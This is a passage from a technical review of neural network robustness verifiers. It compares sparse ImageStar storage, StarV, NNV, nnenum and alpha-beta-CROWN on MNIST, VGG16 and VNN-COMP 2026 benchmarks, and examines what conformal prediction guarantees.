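The zeros gradually disappear in deeper layers because the patch that one changed pixel value can affect grows by two rows and two columns with each 3 × 3 convolution. Max pooling roughly halves the height and width of both the patch and the feature map, so the patch still covers about the same share of the map. By the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the patch can cover 13 × 13 of the 14 × 14 positions.

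The table follows one changed value through the network and compares the storage for 3,000 generators. The storage figures are based on eight bytes per value and four per index or pointer, and exclude the anchor and any generators that ReLU and max pooling layers add.

| Convolutional layer | Feature map | Most nonzero entries per generator | Share of the map | Dense, 3,000 generators | CSR, 3,000 generators |
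|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 224 × 224 × 64 | 576 | 0.02% | 77 GB | 0.03 GB |
| 2nd | 224 × 224 × 64 | 1,600 | 0.05% | 77 GB | 0.07 GB |
| 4th | 112 × 112 × 128 | 6,272 | 0.4% | 39 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 7th | 56 × 56 × 256 | 25,600 | 3% | 19 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 10th | 28 × 28 × 512 | 73,728 | 18% | 10 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 13th | 14 × 14 × 512 | 86,528 | 86% | 2.4 GB | 3.1 GB |

Dense storage wastes the most memory in the early layers, where the feature maps are largest and the generators have the highest proportion of zeros. By the time the generators are mostly nonzero, the maps are small. Under these assumptions, the sparse set takes at most about 3.1 GB, a twenty-fifth of the dense peak. Actual use is probably lower because ReLU layers also set many entries to zero.

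In the last row, CSR takes more space than the dense array because each stored entry takes twelve bytes instead of eight. CSR saves memory only when fewer than two thirds of the entries are nonzero. A program could switch to dense arrays above that fraction.

Sparse storage would still take too much memory if every pixel value of the photograph could change, because the 150,528 generators could take up to about 133 GB after the tenth convolutional layer.

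The arithmetic follows a similar pattern. Passing one dense generator through all thirteen convolutional layers takes about 15.3 billion multiplications. A generator that starts with one nonzero entry takes at most about 1.1 billion, nearly all of them in the last six layers. The running time may not fall as much, because sparse programs must also manage indices and cannot use the regular memory access patterns that make dense arithmetic fast.

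### The MNIST tests again

Tran and colleagues repeated the 2020 darkening attack on the same three MNIST networks. They compared NNV with three forms of ImageStar in StarV, one dense and two sparse.

CSR achieved the largest speed-up on the medium network under the harshest attack, where it took 0.64 seconds per digit and NNV took 5.4, a factor of 8.45. The sparse forms were up to 3.07 times as fast as NNV on the small network and up to 4.60 times as fast on the large one. NNV had become faster since 2020, when it took about 25 seconds per digit in the same setting (if the times published then are totals for 100 digits).

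Most of StarV's speedup over NNV does not come from sparsity, since its dense form was the fastest of the three in 23 of the 27 settings. These include all nine settings on the large network, where it was up to 6.94 times as fast as NNV. The sets have few generators and the images are small, so a dense array takes little memory and the sparse formats only add overhead. Tran and colleagues attribute the speedup to index shifting, which lets both the dense and sparse forms process whole feature maps instead of one pixel value at a time. The VGG19 timings of 2020 are consistent with this, as NNV's max pooling took more than half the time. But StarV is also a new program in another language, and the test does not separate the effect of index shifting from the effect of the new implementation.

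StarV proved the same digits robust with all three forms, as expected, because the storage format does not change the set. NNV proved one or two fewer in four settings.

### VGG16 with 200 to 3,000 changed values

The test that needs sparse storage used the VGG16 network from the 2023 verification competition and one photograph of corn. Tran and colleagues chose 200, 400, 1,000 or 3,000 positions at random and let the value at each one, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to ε = 0.001/255. The time limit was 12 hours.

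The sizes of these "pixel attacks" are evidently counts of individual pixel values rather than of whole pixels with three colours. The output set for an attack of size 200 has only 358 predicate variables, but letting all three colours of 200 pixels vary independently would require 600 predicate variables from the start.

| Changed values | CSR | COO | nnenum | Predicate variables in the output set |
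|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 s | 871 s | 744 s | 358 |
| 400 | 1,089 s | 1,543 s | 1,355 s | 642 |
| 1,000 | 2,512 s | 4,077 s | over 12 hours | 1,613 |
| 3,000 | 7,709 s | 17,362 s | out of memory | 4,871 |

SparseImageStar proved robustness in all four cases. CSR's time grew almost in proportion to the number of changed values, at roughly 2.5 to 3.2 seconds each. At that rate, an attack on all 150,528 values would take about four and a half days to verify, even with enough memory.

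Every other verifier failed on at least two of the four problems:

- NNV, StarV's own dense ImageStar and DeepPoly ran out of memory on all of them.
- Marabou and α,β-CROWN reached the time limit on all of them.
- β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN that Tran and colleagues also ran separately, solved only the problem with 200 values, in about 7.4 hours.

The comparison is slightly uneven because nnenum and both CROWN verifiers analysed a version of VGG16 with max pooling rewritten as ReLUs, while SparseImageStar analysed the original. The rewriting uses three ReLUs per 2 × 2 window, which adds about 4.6 million to the network's 13.6 million. Even with these extra ReLUs, nnenum took only 16% and 24% longer than CSR on the two smaller problems. α,β-CROWN can handle max pooling directly, according to its developers' description in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, so its timeouts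 here are weak evidence of how it would perform on the original network.

At 3,000 generators, the dense arrays for one convolution exceed the computer's memory, as calculated above. At 200 they take about 10 GB, which should fit easily. Temporary copies of the windows or the graphics card's smaller memory might explain why the dense program still failed, but Tran and colleagues do not give a cause. A more careful dense program could perhaps solve the smaller problems.

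### How much the VGG16 proofs cover

With ε = 0.001/255, each value can change by at most a thousandth of one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. The original photograph is therefore the only image in the set that such a file can store. For a classifier that receives only these files, running it once on the photograph would establish as much as the proof.

The sets are still harder to analyse than the DeepFool segments of 2020. They have up to 3,000 independent directions instead of one, and each changed value has a range of 0.002 on the 0 to 255 scale, at least 39 times as wide as in those segments. The test is therefore good evidence that the method can carry thousands of generators through a large network, but it shows very little about the robustness of VGG16, especially since it used only one photograph.

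The small ε also keeps the analysis manageable. The output set for 3,000 values has 1,871 more predicate variables than the input set. If StarV adds one variable per ambiguous value, as the published over-approximation does, only about 0.012% of the network's ReLU and max pooling values were ambiguous. While ranges are narrow, the number of ambiguous values should grow roughly in proportion to ε. At ε = 1/255, which the competition uses for its vision transformer problems on CIFAR-10, the analysis would add almost two million variables. Sparse storage makes each generator smaller but doesn't reduce the number that ReLU layers add.

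StarV's proofs for a "3000-pixel attack" cover one fixed selection of positions, although the phrase could suggest that an attacker may choose which values to change. Tran and colleagues noted in 2020 that ImageStars give no guarantee in terms of the number of changed pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, study attacks limited only by that number, and point out that the set of possible images is not convex. A proof in which all 150,528 values could change by ε would cover every selection of positions at once, but the sparse format may still need too much memory for that case.

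### Checking the 18-fold memory saving

Tran and colleagues measured memory on a smaller problem, with 20 changed values in another image. They report that the sparse forms needed up to 38.91 MB, while NNV and the dense ImageStar needed up to 0.59 GB. They call this an 18-fold saving, but the two figures give a factor of about 15.

Both measurements are consistent with the data that would be stored at VGG16's second convolutional layer. The dense figure equals 23 arrays of 25.7 MB, which would cover the anchor, the 20 original generators and two more generators that an earlier ReLU layer could have added. For CSR, the anchor takes 25.7 MB, the row pointers 12.8 MB and the 20 generators at most 0.4 MB, for a total of 38.9 MB.

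If this count is right, the generators are a tiny part of the sparse total, and 20 of them are too few to show how much memory the format can save. Even if they took no memory, the anchor would limit the saving to 23-fold here. With 3,000 generators, the same layer would take about 0.1 GB instead of 77 GB, although memory use would then peak later in the network, where the saving is smaller.

### Memory in newer verifiers

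nnenum, which ran out of memory on the 3,000-value problem, has changed since that test. Its developers write in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that in 2026 they "improved handling of sparse transformations like convolution layers to use less memory". They give no measurements, so it is unclear whether nnenum could now solve that problem.

Memory also limits other kinds of verifiers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls it the bottleneck of α,β-CROWN, because the network's weights and the matrices for its linear bounds must fit on one graphics card. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs take about 4 GB in single precision. The paper studies ways to divide the weights and bound matrices among several cards, which doesn't require them to be sparse.

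SparseImageStar seems to have had no published follow-up. In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues introduced new set types in NNV3 for weight errors, videos and graphs, but no sparse ImageStar. StarV was not among the 13 tools in that year's competition, so the evidence for its performance on VGG16 still comes from its developers.

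## Results against other verifiers on shared benchmarks

Most test results so far come from developers testing their own tools. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) allows a fairer comparison, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and four of them use star sets.

### How the competition works

A problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark. Researchers propose the benchmarks, and many of these researchers also develop competing tools. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Each team chooses one of three rented machines of equal cost, two of which have a graphics card (GPU).

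A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one, regardless of its speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

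### The tools that use star sets

The table compares the four tools with the winner, α,β-CROWN. The maximum score is 2,400.

| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

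If sampling finds no counterexample, NNV tries a relaxed over-approximation, then a tighter one with a zonotope pre-filter, and finally exact analysis where feasible. It can also use conformal prediction, a probabilistic method, so some of the results listed as proofs in the table may hold only probabilistically.

n2v is a new Python successor to NNV. It offers star sets, zonotopes and simple boxes, along with its own version of conformal prediction. It also runs gradient-based attacks, and 62% of its correct answers are counterexamples, so its score says less about star sets than its place suggests.

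nnenum combines ImageStars and ordinary star sets with zonotopes. It scored on only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. It finished behind SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs one attack and then computes bounds without any case splits.

The group behind nnenum built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. Vibecheck uses six techniques, including star sets, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and the methods that α,β-CROWN uses. Ladner and colleagues do not say which technique solved which problem, so Vibecheck's second place is not evidence for star sets.

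NNV kept its position between 2025 and 2026, while nnenum fell behind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NNV came 5th and nnenum 6th of seven tools in 2025. NNV averaged 50 points per benchmark that year and 48 in 2026. nnenum's average fell from 46 to 20, partly because the competition added benchmarks that nnenum did not enter.

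### Wrong answers

Of nnenum's 58 wrong answers, 54 were on safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. Only two were on networks with convolutional layers, so the errors are weak evidence about ImageStars. Without the penalties for wrong answers, nnenum would have scored about 617 and still come 11th.

The 58 include missing counterexamples, and a stricter rule for counterexamples, which took effect between the 2025 and 2026 results, may explain many of them. NeuralSAT, a verifier that does not use star sets, went from 5 wrong answers in 2025 to 94 in 2026, 86 of them on safeNLP, although its team lists the same version of the code for both years.

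NNV's count of wrong answers also depends on the scoring rules. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. NNV had no wrong answers when they accepted only counterexamples that worked on their own machine, but it had 19 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, and it fell behind nnenum. It also had 19 fewer accepted proofs, so other tools must have found near-counterexamples to properties that NNV had reported as true. Those properties may well hold exactly, with almost no margin.

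The competition also includes a version of SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples. NNV solved none of its 60 problems, and n2v found 14 counterexamples but proved no properties. Since neither tool claimed a proof, the benchmark could not show whether either one produces false proofs.

### VGG16 in the competition

The VGG16 benchmark is the closest match to the tests in earlier sections. Stanley Bak, a co-author of the original ImageStar paper, proposed it to push verifiers towards larger networks. It has 18 problems on one network with 138 million parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the number of pixel values that can change ranges from one to all 150,528, depending on the problem. The time limits total six hours, an average of 20 minutes per problem.

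| Tool | Problems proved | Time for each of the first 15 | The last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 9 to 26 s | 1,051 to 1,103 s each |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 35 to 36 s | one, in 1,059 s |
| PyRAT | 15 | 35 to 59 s | none |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 46 to 63 s | none |
| NNV, nnenum, n2v | 0 | – | – |

No tool found a counterexample. The three tools that rely most on star sets solved none of the problems, not even the one with a single changed value.

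nnenum's failure is surprising. In the StarV tests, it handled 200 changed values well within the average limit here, but on the version of VGG16 with max pooling rewritten as ReLUs. The competition's network has ordinary max pooling layers, which may be why nnenum failed, though a fault in the 2026 version could also explain it.

PyRAT works with zonotopes, which also have generators, and it proved 15 of the problems in under a minute each, so the number of generators cannot be the only obstacle. PyRAT does not need to solve LPs to compute the range of a value, and it can run on a GPU.

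### Is StarV the only tool that can handle 3,000 changed values?

In the 2025 tests by StarV's developers, only StarV's sparse ImageStars could prove VGG16 robust to 3,000 independent changes, while α,β-CROWN timed out.

The competition results make it very unlikely that StarV is still the only tool that can do this. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems, including at least one in which every pixel value could change, and took at most 18 minutes on each. StarV took over two hours when 3,000 values could change.

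The two tests, however, used different photographs and computers, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes in each problem. If the changes in the competition were smaller than the thousandth of a brightness step used in StarV's test, the competition's hardest problem could be easier than StarV's.

The most likely reason for α,β-CROWN's earlier timeouts is that it, too, received the rewritten network. StarV's result still shows what sparse storage adds to the ImageStar method, but not that ImageStars can handle problems that other methods cannot.

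### How the leading tools work

Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools in 2026, as in the previous year, combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound. Like DeepPoly, α,β-CROWN starts with the correct label's score minus another label's score and works backwards through the network, replacing each ReLU with a linear bound, until it has an expression in the pixel values that is never larger than this difference. If the expression's smallest value over the allowed inputs is positive, the network never scores the other label above the correct one on those inputs.

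In the small network used for ReLU layers, the lead over class 2 is 1 + z₁ − z₂, where

z₁ = ReLU(1.5α − 0.5), z₂ = ReLU(α) and −2 ≤ α ≤ 2.

To bound the lead from below, the tool needs a lower bound on z₁ and an upper bound on z₂. It can use

z₁ ≥ s(1.5α − 0.5) for any slope s from 0 to 1, and z₂ ≤ 0.5α + 1.

Substituting both gives

lead ≥ (1.5s − 0.5)α − 0.5s.

The result depends on the slope. With s = 0 the smallest value is −1, and with s = 1 it is −2.5. The best choice is s = 1/3, which cancels α and gives −1/6. This is exactly the minimum that the LP gave for the ImageStar over-approximation of the same network. The tool reaches it without an LP, by adjusting the slopes step by step with gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that trains neural networks. (The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, not to the predicate variable.)

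Since −1/6 is negative, the proof fails, and the tool branches by splitting one ReLU into its two cases:

- If α ≥ 0, then z₂ = α. With s = 2/3, the lead is at least 2/3.
- If α ≤ 0, then z₂ = 0. With s = 0, the lead is at least 1.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. In larger networks, a split adds a constraint on a value deep inside the network. β-CROWN, the part of the tool that handles splits, adds a multiple of this constraint to the bound and optimises the multiple along with the slopes. α,β-CROWN can also add constraints that link several ReLUs, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

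Backward propagation suits large changes to an image. The final check needs only one expression per rival class (999 for VGG16), however many pixel values can change, whereas an ImageStar needs a generator for each of those values. Backward propagation also needs ranges for the ReLU inputs inside the network. Computing them takes further backward passes, but these passes are matrix operations that GPUs do quickly. If each pixel value has its own range, finding the smallest value of an expression takes only a sum.

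Branch-and-bound also splits more selectively than exact ImageStar analysis. The exact analysis splits at every value that changes sign, while branch-and-bound splits only until each case has a positive bound, and a GPU can process many cases at once. When thousands of ReLUs are ambiguous, these differences can determine whether a proof is possible.

Large pixel changes are still hard for every tool. One benchmark has 60 problems on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, all trained to be easier to verify. The limit on how much each pixel value can change ranges from 1/255 to 8/255. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them, found 11 counterexamples and left 22 unsolved. Vibecheck proved 22, and NNV and n2v proved none.

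Star sets do much better when few inputs vary. The Collins RUL benchmark has 62 problems on convolutional networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and in its robustness problems only 2 to 16 inputs change. NNV, n2v and nnenum solved all 62, as did α,β-CROWN. nnenum has no probabilistic mode, so none of its 45 proofs there are probabilistic.

### Residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

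The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use larger convolutional networks with residual connections. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and the TinyImageNet photographs are slightly larger. Each benchmark has 200 problems with a limit of 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and left out images that a basic version of bound propagation could verify.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 proofs | CIFAR-100 counterexamples | TinyImageNet proofs | TinyImageNet counterexamples |
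|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 0 | 35 |

nnenum did not enter either benchmark. NNV has more proofs than PyRAT in both, which would be an impressive result for star sets if NNV had obtained them that way.

Ladner and colleagues do not record which method gave each answer, but conformal prediction probably produced most of these answers. NNV's team describes it as scaling better to larger networks and inputs. In TinyImageNet, 9,408 pixel values can change, so the basis array of the input ImageStar alone would take about 0.7 GB, and every layer would have to process all 9,408 generators. Yet NNV typically took only 30 to 40 seconds. In tests by NNV's developers, star sets did not prove any property on a benchmark of smaller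 networks.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

In the method Tumlin and colleagues describe, NNV first trains a substitute model to imitate the network on the input set. It then draws random images from the set and measures how far the substitute's outputs are from the network's. Finally, it enlarges the substitute's output set to allow for errors of that size. The result is an ordinary star set, so NNV can check it in the usual way.

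The guarantee has two levels. With at least 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of images drawn in the same random way have their outputs inside the computed set. This takes 9,230 random images per property. That number fits a rule that uses the second-largest error in the sample as the bound. Such a bound is too low only if at most one of the images comes from the worst 0.1%, and the chance of this is

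0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.0009994,

just under the permitted 0.1%. With one image fewer, it would be slightly over.

The remaining 0.1% matters a great deal for robustness because an attacker does not choose images at random. Suppose a score is the sum of 9,408 pixel values, each of which can move by up to ε. An attacker can raise the score by 9,408ε by increasing every pixel by ε. Random changes mostly cancel out, and only about one random image in a thousand raises the score by more than 173ε. A statement about 99.9% of random images may therefore not cover score changes 54 times as large, which local robustness has to rule out.

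NNV's answers on TinyImageNet were nevertheless correct. α,β-CROWN proved all 80 of the properties that NNV reported as true. Other tools found counterexamples to 29 properties for which NNV found none, but NNV did not report any of these as true. This may be because the method starts from the substitute's outputs on the whole input set, not just on the random images. These results are good evidence that the method works on these networks. However, the competition awards the same 10 points for a probabilistic answer as for a proof, so NNV's score overstates what it can prove.

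Conformal prediction does not solve every large problem. Tumlin and colleagues used it on three of the 72 problems in a benchmark for a small object detector, taking about two minutes on each. NNV solved none of the 72 in the 2026 competition.

### NNV3 and the MathWorks library

Tumlin and colleagues also compared NNV3 with the AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. They report the method used in these tests, so the results are clearer evidence about star sets.

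On 30 problems from OVAL21, a benchmark of small CIFAR-10 networks, NNV with over-approximate star sets proved no properties. It found 10 violations, returned "unknown" 14 times and reached the 15-minute limit 6 times. The MathWorks library also proved no properties and found 9 violations, but it took an average of 0.28 seconds per problem, compared with 33 seconds for NNV.

On Collins RUL, the two tools had identical results, with 10 properties proved, 47 violated and 5 unknown. NNV was about twice as fast. These counts differ from the competition's, where several tools proved 45 of 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 17. The benchmark comes with a script that generates new properties from a random seed, so the two tests may have used different properties.

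Matching this library's results is not a high standard, because for general conditions on the outputs it can only compute a separate range for each value. On 40 ACAS Xu problems, it proved none, while over-approximate star sets proved 19 in under a second each on average. Exact star sets proved 17 and timed out on another 17. nnenum, which also uses star sets, solved 183 of the competition's 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of about two minutes, so NNV's timeouts are probably due more to its implementation than to star sets.

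The library offers DeepPoly for ordinary robustness problems, and Tumlin and colleagues used it on a small residual network for MNIST. NNV used relaxed star sets that skip half of the linear programs. Both tools proved all 25 test images robust at every perturbation size, so their results differ only in running time.

| Largest change per pixel value | NNV3 | MathWorks library |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |
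| 2/255 | 8.8 s | 10.3 s |
| 4/255 | 13.9 s | 10.3 s |
| 8/255 | 34.9 s | 10.4 s |

NNV was faster than DeepPoly for the two smallest changes but took more than three times as long for the largest. Star sets need more linear programs as the change gets larger, while DeepPoly does the same amount of work for any size of change.
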